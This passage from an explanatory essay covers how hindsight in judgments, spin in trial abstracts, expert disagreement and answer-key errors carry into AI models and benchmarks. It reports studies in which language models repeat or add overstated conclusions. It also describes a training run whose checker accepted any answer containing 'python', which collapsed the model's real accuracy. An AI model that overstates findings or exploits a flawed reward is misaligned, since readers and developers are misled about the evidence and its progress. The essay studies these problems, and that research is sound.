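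Suppose 100 tenants fall on unlit stairs while looking at their phones, and the courts find 40 of them careless. The judgments mention the phone in 36 of these 40 cases, because it explains the finding, but in only 12 of the other 60, where it made no difference. A model that predicts carelessness whenever a judgment mentions a phone will be right in 84 of the 100 cases (36 careless and 48 not). But the parties' original submissions all mention the phone. If the same model is given those instead, it will predict carelessness every time and be right in only 40 cases, while never predicting carelessness would be right in 60. The model has learned what judges write after finding a tenant careless, which doesn't help it predict which tenants they will find careless.

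*Santa Clara* shows how much an account of a case can change with the outcome. The railroad raised six defences, the last of them about fences. The lower court decided for the railroad largely on constitutional grounds, which the lawyers had argued at length. Someone forecasting the result from the lower court's opinion would have had little reason to concentrate on fences. Harlan's opinion explains carefully where the fences stood and who had the power to assess them, because the Court decided the case on that issue. A model that read this explanation would have a strong hint about the result.

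A fair test of a forecasting model uses only documents that existed before the decision. If the model is less accurate than when it reads the court's statement of facts for the same cases, the difference estimates how much it had relied on hindsight. Training the model on old judgments and testing it on newer ones does not solve the problem, because the newer judgments contain hindsight too.

Hindsight affects summaries as well as forecasts. Even a summary that follows a judgment perfectly can pass on a one-sided account if the judge left out facts that would have helped the loser. The Clearinghouse's writers also select which documents to keep. Under their guidelines, they should always include the complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's case, but rarely or never the answer, which gives the defendant's response. Shen and colleagues also warn that the collection favours cases that plaintiffs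 win, since these usually last longer and attract more attention. A model trained on the collection is therefore exposed to the plaintiff's account of the facts far more often than the defendant's, and usually in cases where the plaintiff wins.

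## Do models carry on what scientific abstracts overstate or leave out?

Researchers write the abstracts of their own papers, so unlike the editor of a headnote, they have something to gain from how the summary reads. Journals and readers tend to prefer treatments that work. A researcher can satisfy that preference without writing anything false, by choosing which results to mention and emphasize. A model trained to turn papers into abstracts would learn to make the same choices.

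### Spin in a cancer trial

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a trial comparing two treatments for advanced breast cancer in 400 women. The primary outcome, or main measure, was the time before the cancer progressed. The rate of progression was 8% lower on treatment A than on treatment B, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

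The abstract nevertheless concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B and that the results slightly favoured it. Among patients whose tumours responded, it reports a median of 19.0 months before progression on A and 10.8 on B. It omits the death rates, which were 35.4% on A and 33.5% on B, and the time until treatment failed, which did not differ significantly. A neutral version that other researchers wrote for a later experiment includes both outcomes and concludes that A "was not more effective". That is fairer but still a little strong, because the result does not rule out a 26% improvement.

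Researchers call this kind of reporting spin. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010) defines spin as any way of reporting, whatever the motive, that highlights a treatment's benefit despite a nonsignificant primary outcome or distracts readers from that outcome. Every number can still be correct, so someone who checked the breast cancer abstract against the paper one sentence at a time might find very few errors.

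### How often do people overstate?

The same study looked for spin in trials published in December 2006. Of 616 reports, 72 had a clear primary outcome with no significant difference. Of these, 42 (58%) had spin in the abstract's conclusions, 36 (50%) in the main text's conclusions, and 13 in the title.

Later reviews found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts (*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*), 78% of 51 abstracts (*Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*) and 35% of 71 trials (*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*). The reviewers chose trials and counted spin somewhat differently, so the gaps between specialties may not mean much.

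Spin is a systematic error, because it tends to appear when a trial's main result is disappointing, and that result is in the paper the model summarizes. A model trained on papers like the 72 above would therefore learn to put spin in its conclusions about such trials roughly as often as the researchers did. Some of this spin would be copied, since half of the papers also had spin in their main-text conclusions.

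Abstracts also contain simpler mistakes. *Accuracy of data in abstracts of published research articles* (1999) compared 44 abstracts from each of six medical journals with their articles. Depending on the journal, between 18% and 68% of the abstracts had data that contradicted the article or did not appear in it. A single discrepancy was enough for an abstract to be counted, so many of them may not have misled readers.

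University press releases are further removed from the evidence than abstracts are. For *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper, for example by turning "associated with" into "causes".

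| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal, cell or simulation studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Judging by these figures, journalists seem to mostly pass on exaggeration already in the press release. But the evidence is correlational, as Sumner and colleagues point out. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate in a particular way, so the press officer and the journalist could each do it independently. The researchers think this is less likely because journalists get so much of their science news from press releases.

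Similar evidence links news stories to abstracts. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* examined 70 trials with press releases and found spin in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions and 47% of the press releases. Sumner and colleagues report that only four of 41 related news stories had spin when the abstract had none.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that causal overstatement became less common in later press releases. A model trained on older releases could therefore learn to overstate causation more often than newer ones do.

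The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer abstract with or without spin. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the assignment was random, the spin very probably caused the difference.

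### Repeating an overstatement

An overstatement can get into a model's summary in three ways. The model may repeat one from the text it is summarizing. It may have learned to overstate from many abstracts and press releases. Or it may overstate for another reason, for example because the people who rated its answers in training preferred confident ones. Repetition is easy to recognize because the overstatement is already in the input. The other two causes look the same in the output, and telling them apart requires an experiment that changes the training.

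Yun and colleagues tested whether language models repeat spin, using the 30 pairs of abstracts from the experiment with clinicians. Each pair describes the same cancer trial, once in the original wording with spin and once in a neutral version of about the same length, with the treatments' names hidden. They gave both versions to 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several models specialized in medicine, and asked the same question about benefit that the clinicians had answered.

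On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, nearly five times the difference in the clinicians' ratings. In one pair, the version with spin emphasizes a subgroup of women with mildly abnormal screening results, in which an additional test found more precancerous growths (14.4% against 11.4%). The neutral version gives the result for all the women, 21.8% against 19.9%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 for the version with spin and 3 for the neutral one.

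When the researchers asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time and the average model 67%. Yet even the models that were right more than 80% of the time were swayed by spin more than the clinicians were. Asking for both judgments in one prompt, first whether the abstract contained spin and then how beneficial the treatment was, cut the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14. Telling the models which abstracts had spin reduced it only to 1.94.

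The models also summarized all 60 abstracts in language simple enough for a ten-year-old. Three of the models then rated each treatment's benefit from these summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, so the summaries had kept some of it.

How much a patient would notice is uncertain, because no people rated the summaries and the three models that judged them were themselves easily swayed. The size of the difference depended more on which model judged the summary than on which model wrote it. Yun and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the models made the spin worse. A second experiment used 150 abstracts from other specialties, and GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The average difference on the original abstracts fell to 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o removed the spin less thoroughly than people had.

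Because the two abstracts in a pair describe the same trial, this is good evidence that spin in the input affects the output. It doesn't show what the models had learned from abstracts in training. Faithfulness to the abstract also isn't enough to keep spin out of a summary. Language models can summarize cancer research with considerable faithfulness, according to *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, but a faithful summary of the breast cancer abstract would still tell readers that treatment A was at least as effective.

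### Adding an overstatement

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for overstatements that were not in the source. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles.

They classed a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on whom it applied to, used the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

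The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts did. The second prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

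Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude worse, for unknown reasons. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles'. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If these models learned to generalize from human writing, they probably didn't learn it from summaries like these.

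A broad conclusion can still be correct. Saying that caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" extra heartbeats counts as broader than saying it "did not", but most readers would hardly notice the difference, and the broader claim may well be true. The researchers judged only whether each summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence justified the claim, so the percentages are a better measure of the tendency to generalize than of harm.

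This experiment shows that models add overstatements, but not where they learned to do it. Only 20 of the 100 original medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science and psychology journals. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries with the simple prompt, those figures rose to 50 and 91. The model may have learned the usual style of scientific abstracts and applied it to medicine, where leading journals often prefer the past tense. Or it may have a general tendency to make broad claims, which had little effect on the science figure because most of those abstracts already made them.

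Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have learned to overgeneralize from scientific writing, which often does so, or that human raters may have rewarded answers that sounded confident and widely applicable. *Generics in science communication* reports that language models gave general scientific claims higher ratings than both laypeople and scientists did, so a third possibility is that models may find such claims more credible.

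A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on abstracts with overstatements and the other on abstracts of the same papers without them, much as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did with chart descriptions. Prompting models that are already trained can't replace that experiment.

### Newer models

The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old. The closest later test is in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026). Its systems wrote long reports from many documents, and the researchers had no human reports to compare them with, so it isn't a replication. The researchers looked for conclusions that were stronger than the cited documents justified. For example, one report included the claim that a family of image-recognition models needs far fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting. The cited evidence supported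 some advantages in particular comparisons, but these models often have as many parameters as their rivals or more, and can overfit more when data are scarce.

An automated procedure picked out each report's main conclusions and searched the cited documents for evidence for and against them. A language model then scored each conclusion from 1 (fair) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On one set of research questions, 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models were the most careful in the earlier study, so advice about which company's model to use seems to go out of date quickly.

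The exact percentages are uncertain. In a sample of 73 conclusions, a person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of those that the model had scored 3 or more. The two human scorers also sometimes disagreed with each other.

Part of the problem was that the systems opened few of the pages they cited: only 19% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5. For the rest, they relied on search results, which may leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave each model the full text of the documents, instructions to match its claims to the evidence, or both. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

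| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

The combination removed more than half of the overstated conclusions. This time an instruction helped, perhaps because it addressed the strength of claims rather than inaccuracy in general. But a quarter of Claude's conclusions were still too strong when it had all the evidence, so missing text can't be the only cause.

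### Rewriting a summary again and again

A finding may pass through several summaries before it reaches a reader or a training set. *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) imitated this process with 700 chains of rewriting, which started from more than 200 paragraphs of news, law, medicine and science. Each person or model in a chain received only the previous summary and wrote a new one of 50 to 60 words.

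The researchers describe the chains as having five steps, but the chains that mixed people and models had only two. The table shows two automatic scores, both from 0 to 1. One estimates whether the summary follows from the original paragraph, and the other uses BERTScore to measure how similar the summary is to that paragraph.

| Who wrote the summaries | Steps | Follows from the original | Similarity to the original |
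|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA 3 8B throughout | 5 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| A person, then LLaMA 3 8B | 2 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, then a person | 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Acharjee and colleagues' scores offer little support for their suggestion that models can improve on what people write. They emphasize that meaning survived well when the model refined a person's summary, but the reverse order did about as well, and the mixed chains had an obvious advantage over the others because they were three steps shorter. The researchers also don't compare the person's summary before and after the model revised it.

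An improvement of that kind would also be surprising in theory, because the model never saw the original paragraph and could restore a missing fact only by guessing from general knowledge. It could certainly make the summary clearer, but that wouldn't by itself make the summary more faithful.

The comparison between the five-step chains is fairer, and there the model did keep closer to the original than people did, as did four other models. (The paper's conclusion describes the model chains as drifting most, which contradicts its own figures.) However, the scores are poorly suited to detecting overstatement. "The drug shrank tumours" follows logically from "the drug shrank tumours in mice", so a summary can omit "in mice" and still score highly.

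Models seem to lose qualifications like this first. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed information from model to model up to 100 times. The place, the organization and the central people usually survived, while hedges, quotations and qualifying language disappeared quickly. When the researchers then asked the model to present the result to a human reader, the average number of surviving details rose only from 8.7 to 8.8.

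## What happens when experts mislabel cases or disagree about them?

An expert's label, such as a diagnosis, a severity grade or the answer to an exam question, is a very short summary. A doctor who grades a patient "B" reduces a screen full of readings to one letter, which leaves out any doubts the doctor had and has no wording to check against the record. If two doctors grade the same patient differently, the labels alone don't show which of them is right, or whether there is a right answer.

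### Why experts give different labels

Suppose two intensive-care doctors grade how ill their patients are, from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable). One of them may mean B but type D. Slips like this are mostly random, so a model trained on enough cases can average them out.

The doctors may also use E differently. One might keep it for patients who are close to death, while the other uses it for anyone on a high dose of adrenaline. Each doctor is consistent, so a model can learn either rule, but a model trained on both doctors' labels will learn a mixture.

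Sometimes a doctor labels a case using information that the model's input lacks. For example, a doctor at the bedside may have seen the patient improving, which a single set of readings doesn't show. More careful labelling won't help the model here, because the reason for the label isn't in its input.

Finally, the doctors may know the same facts, use the same definitions and still disagree, for example about whether a patient is well enough to leave. In that case there may be no correct label for the model to learn.

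It's hard to tell from the labels alone which of these causes is responsible, but having each expert label some cases twice helps. An expert who contradicts their own earlier label has probably slipped or guessed, while one who contradicts only colleagues probably has a different habit or opinion.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two experts agree can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If two radiologists each report a tumour in 10% of X-rays, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If they agree on 90% of X-rays, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

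Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two experts, corrected for chance. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works even when some experts labelled only some of the cases, and it can count a disagreement between labels B and C as smaller than one between A and E.

Medical experts often score low on measures of agreement. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found a kappa of 0.34 for pathologists classifying breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.085 for clinical annotators identifying pneumonia from chest X-ray reports. The number is more informative than the verbal rating, because a kappa around 0.3 is "minimal" on one common scale and "fair" on another.

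Agreement statistics such as kappa don't measure accuracy. Radiologists who all miss the same small tumours will have a high kappa, and a low kappa doesn't show who is wrong.

### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues tested how disagreement among experts affects the models trained on their labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital independently graded the same 60 cases from A to E, using six readings: adrenaline dose, noradrenaline dose, oxygen supplied, blood oxygen level, blood pressure and heart rate. The researchers then trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on each consultant's grades.

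The paper says the consultants disagreed with each other about as much as its models later did on outside data. It gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 for the Glasgow cases, but reports it as part of the models' internal testing, so the figure may describe the models' grades rather than the consultants'.

The outside data were 2,600 sets of readings from HiRID, a separate intensive-care dataset. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died. Agreement between pairs of models averaged a kappa of 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A patient's grade would therefore have depended heavily on which consultant labelled the training data. The models agreed less about the patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267).

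Two of the consultants show how a habit can pass into a model. The researchers call a consultant's grades learnable if a model can reproduce them well from the readings, and the grades of Consultants 2 and 8 were among the most learnable. But these two used the scale very differently:

| Who graded | Cases graded C | Cases graded E |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant 2, Glasgow cases | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Consultant 2's model, outside data | 1.4% | 11.2% |
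| Consultant 8, Glasgow cases | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Consultant 8's model, outside data | 12.5% | 1.5% |

Each model reproduced how readily its consultant gave the most severe grade, and kappa between the two models was only 0.27. Neither consultant seems to have been careless. A developer with only one consultant's labels would have seen a model that fitted them well, with no sign that another consultant's labels would have produced a different model.

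### Does a majority vote help?

A common remedy is to have several experts label each case and keep the most common label. This works well when their errors are independent. If eleven experts each mislabel 20% of cases at random and there are two possible labels, the majority will be wrong only about 1% of the time. But if all eleven tend to make the same mistake, the majority label will repeat it. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out that voting on labels for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reduces random errors but doesn't fix annotators' systematic biases.

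Sylolypavan and colleagues found that a majority vote could do badly even when the experts' habits differed. They counted a model as correct on the outside data if it graded a patient A in the hour before discharge or E in the hour before death. A model trained on the majority grades of all eleven consultants scored 0.254 out of 1. When they used only the consultants whose grades were easiest for a model to learn, the majority-vote model scored 0.438, higher than almost any single consultant's model. They recommend checking how consistently each expert applies their own rules before combining the labels.

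The advice is sensible, but this test supports it only weakly. Half of the patients left intensive care alive, so a model that graded everyone A would have scored 0.5 and beaten both majority votes. The scoring also treats B, C and D as wrong for every patient, which favours consultants who use the ends of the scale. Consultant 1's model got only 337 of the 1,300 discharges and 229 of the 1,300 deaths right, but Consultant 1 had graded how ill patients were rather than predicting what would happen in the next hour.

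The choice of consultants may have mattered for the same reason. Consultants 2 and 4 were among the most learnable, and their models also identified the most discharges. When the researchers used readings from five hours instead of one and accepted less extreme grades, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one. The experiment had only 60 training cases, so it is much better evidence that consultants' habits pass into models than it is of how best to combine the models.

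### When there may be no right answer

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, studied labels that depend more openly on judgement. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with the help of a language model, and physicians reviewed and edited them. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go. The labels record whether each recommendation promotes, violates or is neutral towards each of four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice.

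Eight physicians then relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, with two or three assigned to each case. On average, two physicians chose the same label 59% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.527. Most disagreements (83%) were about whether a value was involved, not whether a recommendation promoted or violated it. These labels describe ethical values in cases chosen to be difficult, so physicians would probably agree more often on routine diagnoses.

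Another 25 physicians chose between the recommendations, but they agreed little (Fleiss' kappa = 0.244). In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A developer who kept only the majority's choice would lose the information that many competent doctors had chosen differently.

Chandak and colleagues asked each of twelve language models about every case ten times. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times, and its answers varied hardly more when the physicians were more divided. Training that rewards only the majority's answer would produce this kind of consistency, but the researchers hadn't trained these models, so the experiment doesn't show what caused it.

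### Wrong labels in a medical test

When experts disagree about a judgement, researchers have no correct labels against which to measure the harm from errors. Medical risk scores are easier to study because they have published formulas. In MedCalc-Bench, a widely used benchmark, a model calculates one of 55 such scores from a patient's notes. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the benchmark's answers and measured how the wrong ones affected both testing and training.

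Language models helped produce the original labels. GPT-3.5 matched patients to questions, GPT-4 picked out the relevant facts, and scripts calculated the scores. In one case, GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, which gave an impossible value. One script counted part of a coma score twice. Another question required a correction meant for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

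For the audit, five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each score from the notes without seeing the original answer, with the option to mark the notes as insufficient. They agreed closely enough on 887 of the 1,047 test questions. For 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and for another 66, the result was that the score couldn't be calculated. On this basis, at least 27% of the test's labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute.

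Physicians then calculated 50 of the scores, one physician per case. Their answers matched 37 of the recalculated labels and 10 of the original ones.

These errors made leading models look much worse than they were. Four of them scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions with the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected ones. Ye and colleagues think Anthropic probably used the original labels for results it published with a healthcare product in January 2026.

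To measure the effect on training, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones. Both began with 28% accuracy on the 50 physician-checked cases. Late in training, the first averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%. On the full set of 887, the figures were 62.6% and 71.4%, but that comparison slightly favours the second copy because the labels used for grading came from the same procedure as its training labels. On three related medical tests, the second copy's advantage was only about 1 point.

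This is good evidence that wrong labels can do lasting harm in training. But the original labels came partly from language models, so the experiment shows the harm from wrong labels in general, not from experts' mistakes in particular. Physicians might make fewer errors, or different ones that are harder to notice.

The researchers also chose the 50 cases from those where the original and recalculated labels disagreed most, so the physicians' results don't mean that 80% of all the original labels are wrong, or 26% of all the new ones. For the same reason, the 13.5-point gap is larger than it would be on an ordinary sample. The gap also amounts to only about seven cases, and the published confidence interval (10.6 to 16.6 points) seems too narrow for such a small sample.

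### Can reinforcement learning tolerate wrong rewards?

The MedCalc-Bench result seems to conflict with several 2025 papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer against an answer key. The best known is *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues. According to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), Shao and colleagues found that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

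Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program hadn't recognized the same answer in a different form. They removed all the correct answers they could find, 16.4% of the total, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. Its accuracy was now 8 to 10% lower than after training on correct answers, depending on the test. The model also did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, as the instructions required.

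The two results are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Mislabelled answers could plausibly explain the difference between a loss of 5% and a loss of 9%. The papers also emphasize different comparisons. Shao and colleagues stressed how much the model had improved since the start of training, while Zhu and Kang stressed how far it fell short of one trained on correct answers. A model can improve a good deal by learning to present answers it could already work out, even if it learns no mathematics from the rewards.

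The effect of incorrect rewards depends on the starting model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment and found that random and incorrect rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, or even harmed it. One proposed explanation is that Qwen had already seen some of the test problems. The prompt format also lowered the Qwen models' starting scores, which would make any later improvement look larger.

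Even random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour that a model already has, according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests an explanation based on clipping, the usual limit on how far a single training update can change the model's probabilities. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are and provide no information about which answers are correct.

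The kind of error matters at least as much as the number. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Unless such errors are very common, correct answers still receive higher rewards on average than incorrect ones, though by a smaller margin. In one experiment in the review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

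An error that a model can learn to trigger is much more dangerous. In another experiment in the review, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the share of questions the model got right fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. An expert's habit could have a similar effect if it depends on something the model controls. For example, if graders give full marks to any summary that mentions a follow-up appointment, the model will learn to mention one for every patient.

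An untrained copy of the same model produced the incorrect answers in Zhu and Kang's main experiment, so they weren't random. Training therefore rewarded the model for mistakes it was already inclined to make, and its average reward was 149% higher than with the correct answer key. The rising reward would have given a developer a false impression of progress.

Researchers have not settled how many wrong answers a model can tolerate in training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the wrong answers were also the model's own most common mistakes. Most models did almost as well with 30% wrong answers as with none, and Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with as many as 70%. Other combinations of model and subject got worse at 50%. Zhu and Kang found some loss at every level, but it was only about 1.5% with 10% wrong answers, and another researcher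 might reasonably call that robust.

Zhu and Kang's second experiment is more informative about expert labels because the errors were human. It used BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each paired with a query that people wrote in the database language SQL to answer it. The researchers checked 600 training examples and had to correct 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original or corrected examples, and tested them on questions that another team had corrected. Training on the original examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1%. The people who wrote the queries weren't necessarily experts in every subject the databases covered, but their mistakes are much closer to ordinary professional error than random rewards are.

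### When do errors change which model comes first?

Errors in a test's answer key lower every model's score, but they don't always change how the models rank. Suppose 20% of the key's answers are wrong, and two models answer 80% and 75% of the questions correctly. If neither model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key, and each is as accurate on the mislabeled questions as on the rest, they score 64% and 60%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, and the ranking stays the same.

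Now suppose the weaker model learned from the experts who wrote the key and repeats half of their mistakes. It gains another 10 points and scores 70%, above the stronger model's 64%. Errors in the key can therefore change the models' ranking when they affect the models unequally, especially if the models are close to begin with.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that experts wrote to test AI, has both mislabeled and disputed answers. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then checked the whole exam with experts and language models. They accepted 668 questions as written, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the other 689.

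One question was about how often a language model should accept a draft model's proposed words if the two models are identical. The correct answer is exactly 100% of the time, but the official answer was less than 100% because the expert had confused tiny rounding differences in the hardware with a property of the method.

The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only text questions where the researchers changed the question or the answer.

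| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
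| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

On the full exam, the repairs broke a tie but otherwise did not change the models' ranking. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first, and DeepSeek went from 12 points behind the leader to 5. Someone using the full exam to choose a model would have made the same choice with or without the repairs, but would have underestimated how close some of the models were.

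Tests like this may accumulate errors because of how developers build them. Developers often keep only the questions that current models fail, and a model also "fails" when its answer is right but the key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect in ImageNet photographs and found that about 11% of all labels were wrong, but 61% were wrong among the images that all 66 image classifiers had failed. Correcting one test built this way moved models in the top ten by at most two places.

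Writing a clear question can be as hard as knowing the answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six physics tests. Of 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol, the physicists attributed 194 to flawed questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading, and 19 to the model. One question asked for an energy without saying which of two standard conventions to use, although the answers differ by a factor of four. The question's writer presumably had one convention in mind and didn't notice it was missing, much as a doctor writing a discharge summary may forget that the record leaves out something the doctor knows.

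The models' ranking changed on some of these tests. On 50 questions in condensed matter theory, Kimi K3 originally led GPT-5.6-Sol by 61.5% to 61.0%. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.2%, Claude Fable 5 85.2% and Kimi K3 84.2%. GPT-5.6-Sol also rose from last to first among three models on PHYBench, but that result is less trustworthy because the physicists had reviewed only the questions it had failed, and removed the flawed ones. This could favour it over models that had failed different flawed questions. Much of the problem on PHYBench also came from the grading program, which had rejected correct formulas written in a different form.

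Poorly worded questions can change how models rank even when the answer key is correct. In *BenchMarker* (2026), removing badly written multiple-choice questions moved models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number of questions at random.

The largest changes come from SQL benchmarks. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of one set of BIRD test questions. One question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the expected query used a column that also counted kindergarten. They corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, some of which moved by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

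With only 100 questions and many systems close together, a few corrections can move a system several places, so the new order isn't definitive either. But CHESS gained 19 questions, which is hard to dismiss. Developers built these systems specifically for this kind of task, and BIRD supplies training examples as well as test questions, so some systems may have learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, and lost points when those mistakes were corrected in the answer key. Jin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why some systems' scores fell after the corrections while most general-purpose models' scores on the science exams rose together.

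## Is an expert's summary still a good standard for scoring a model?

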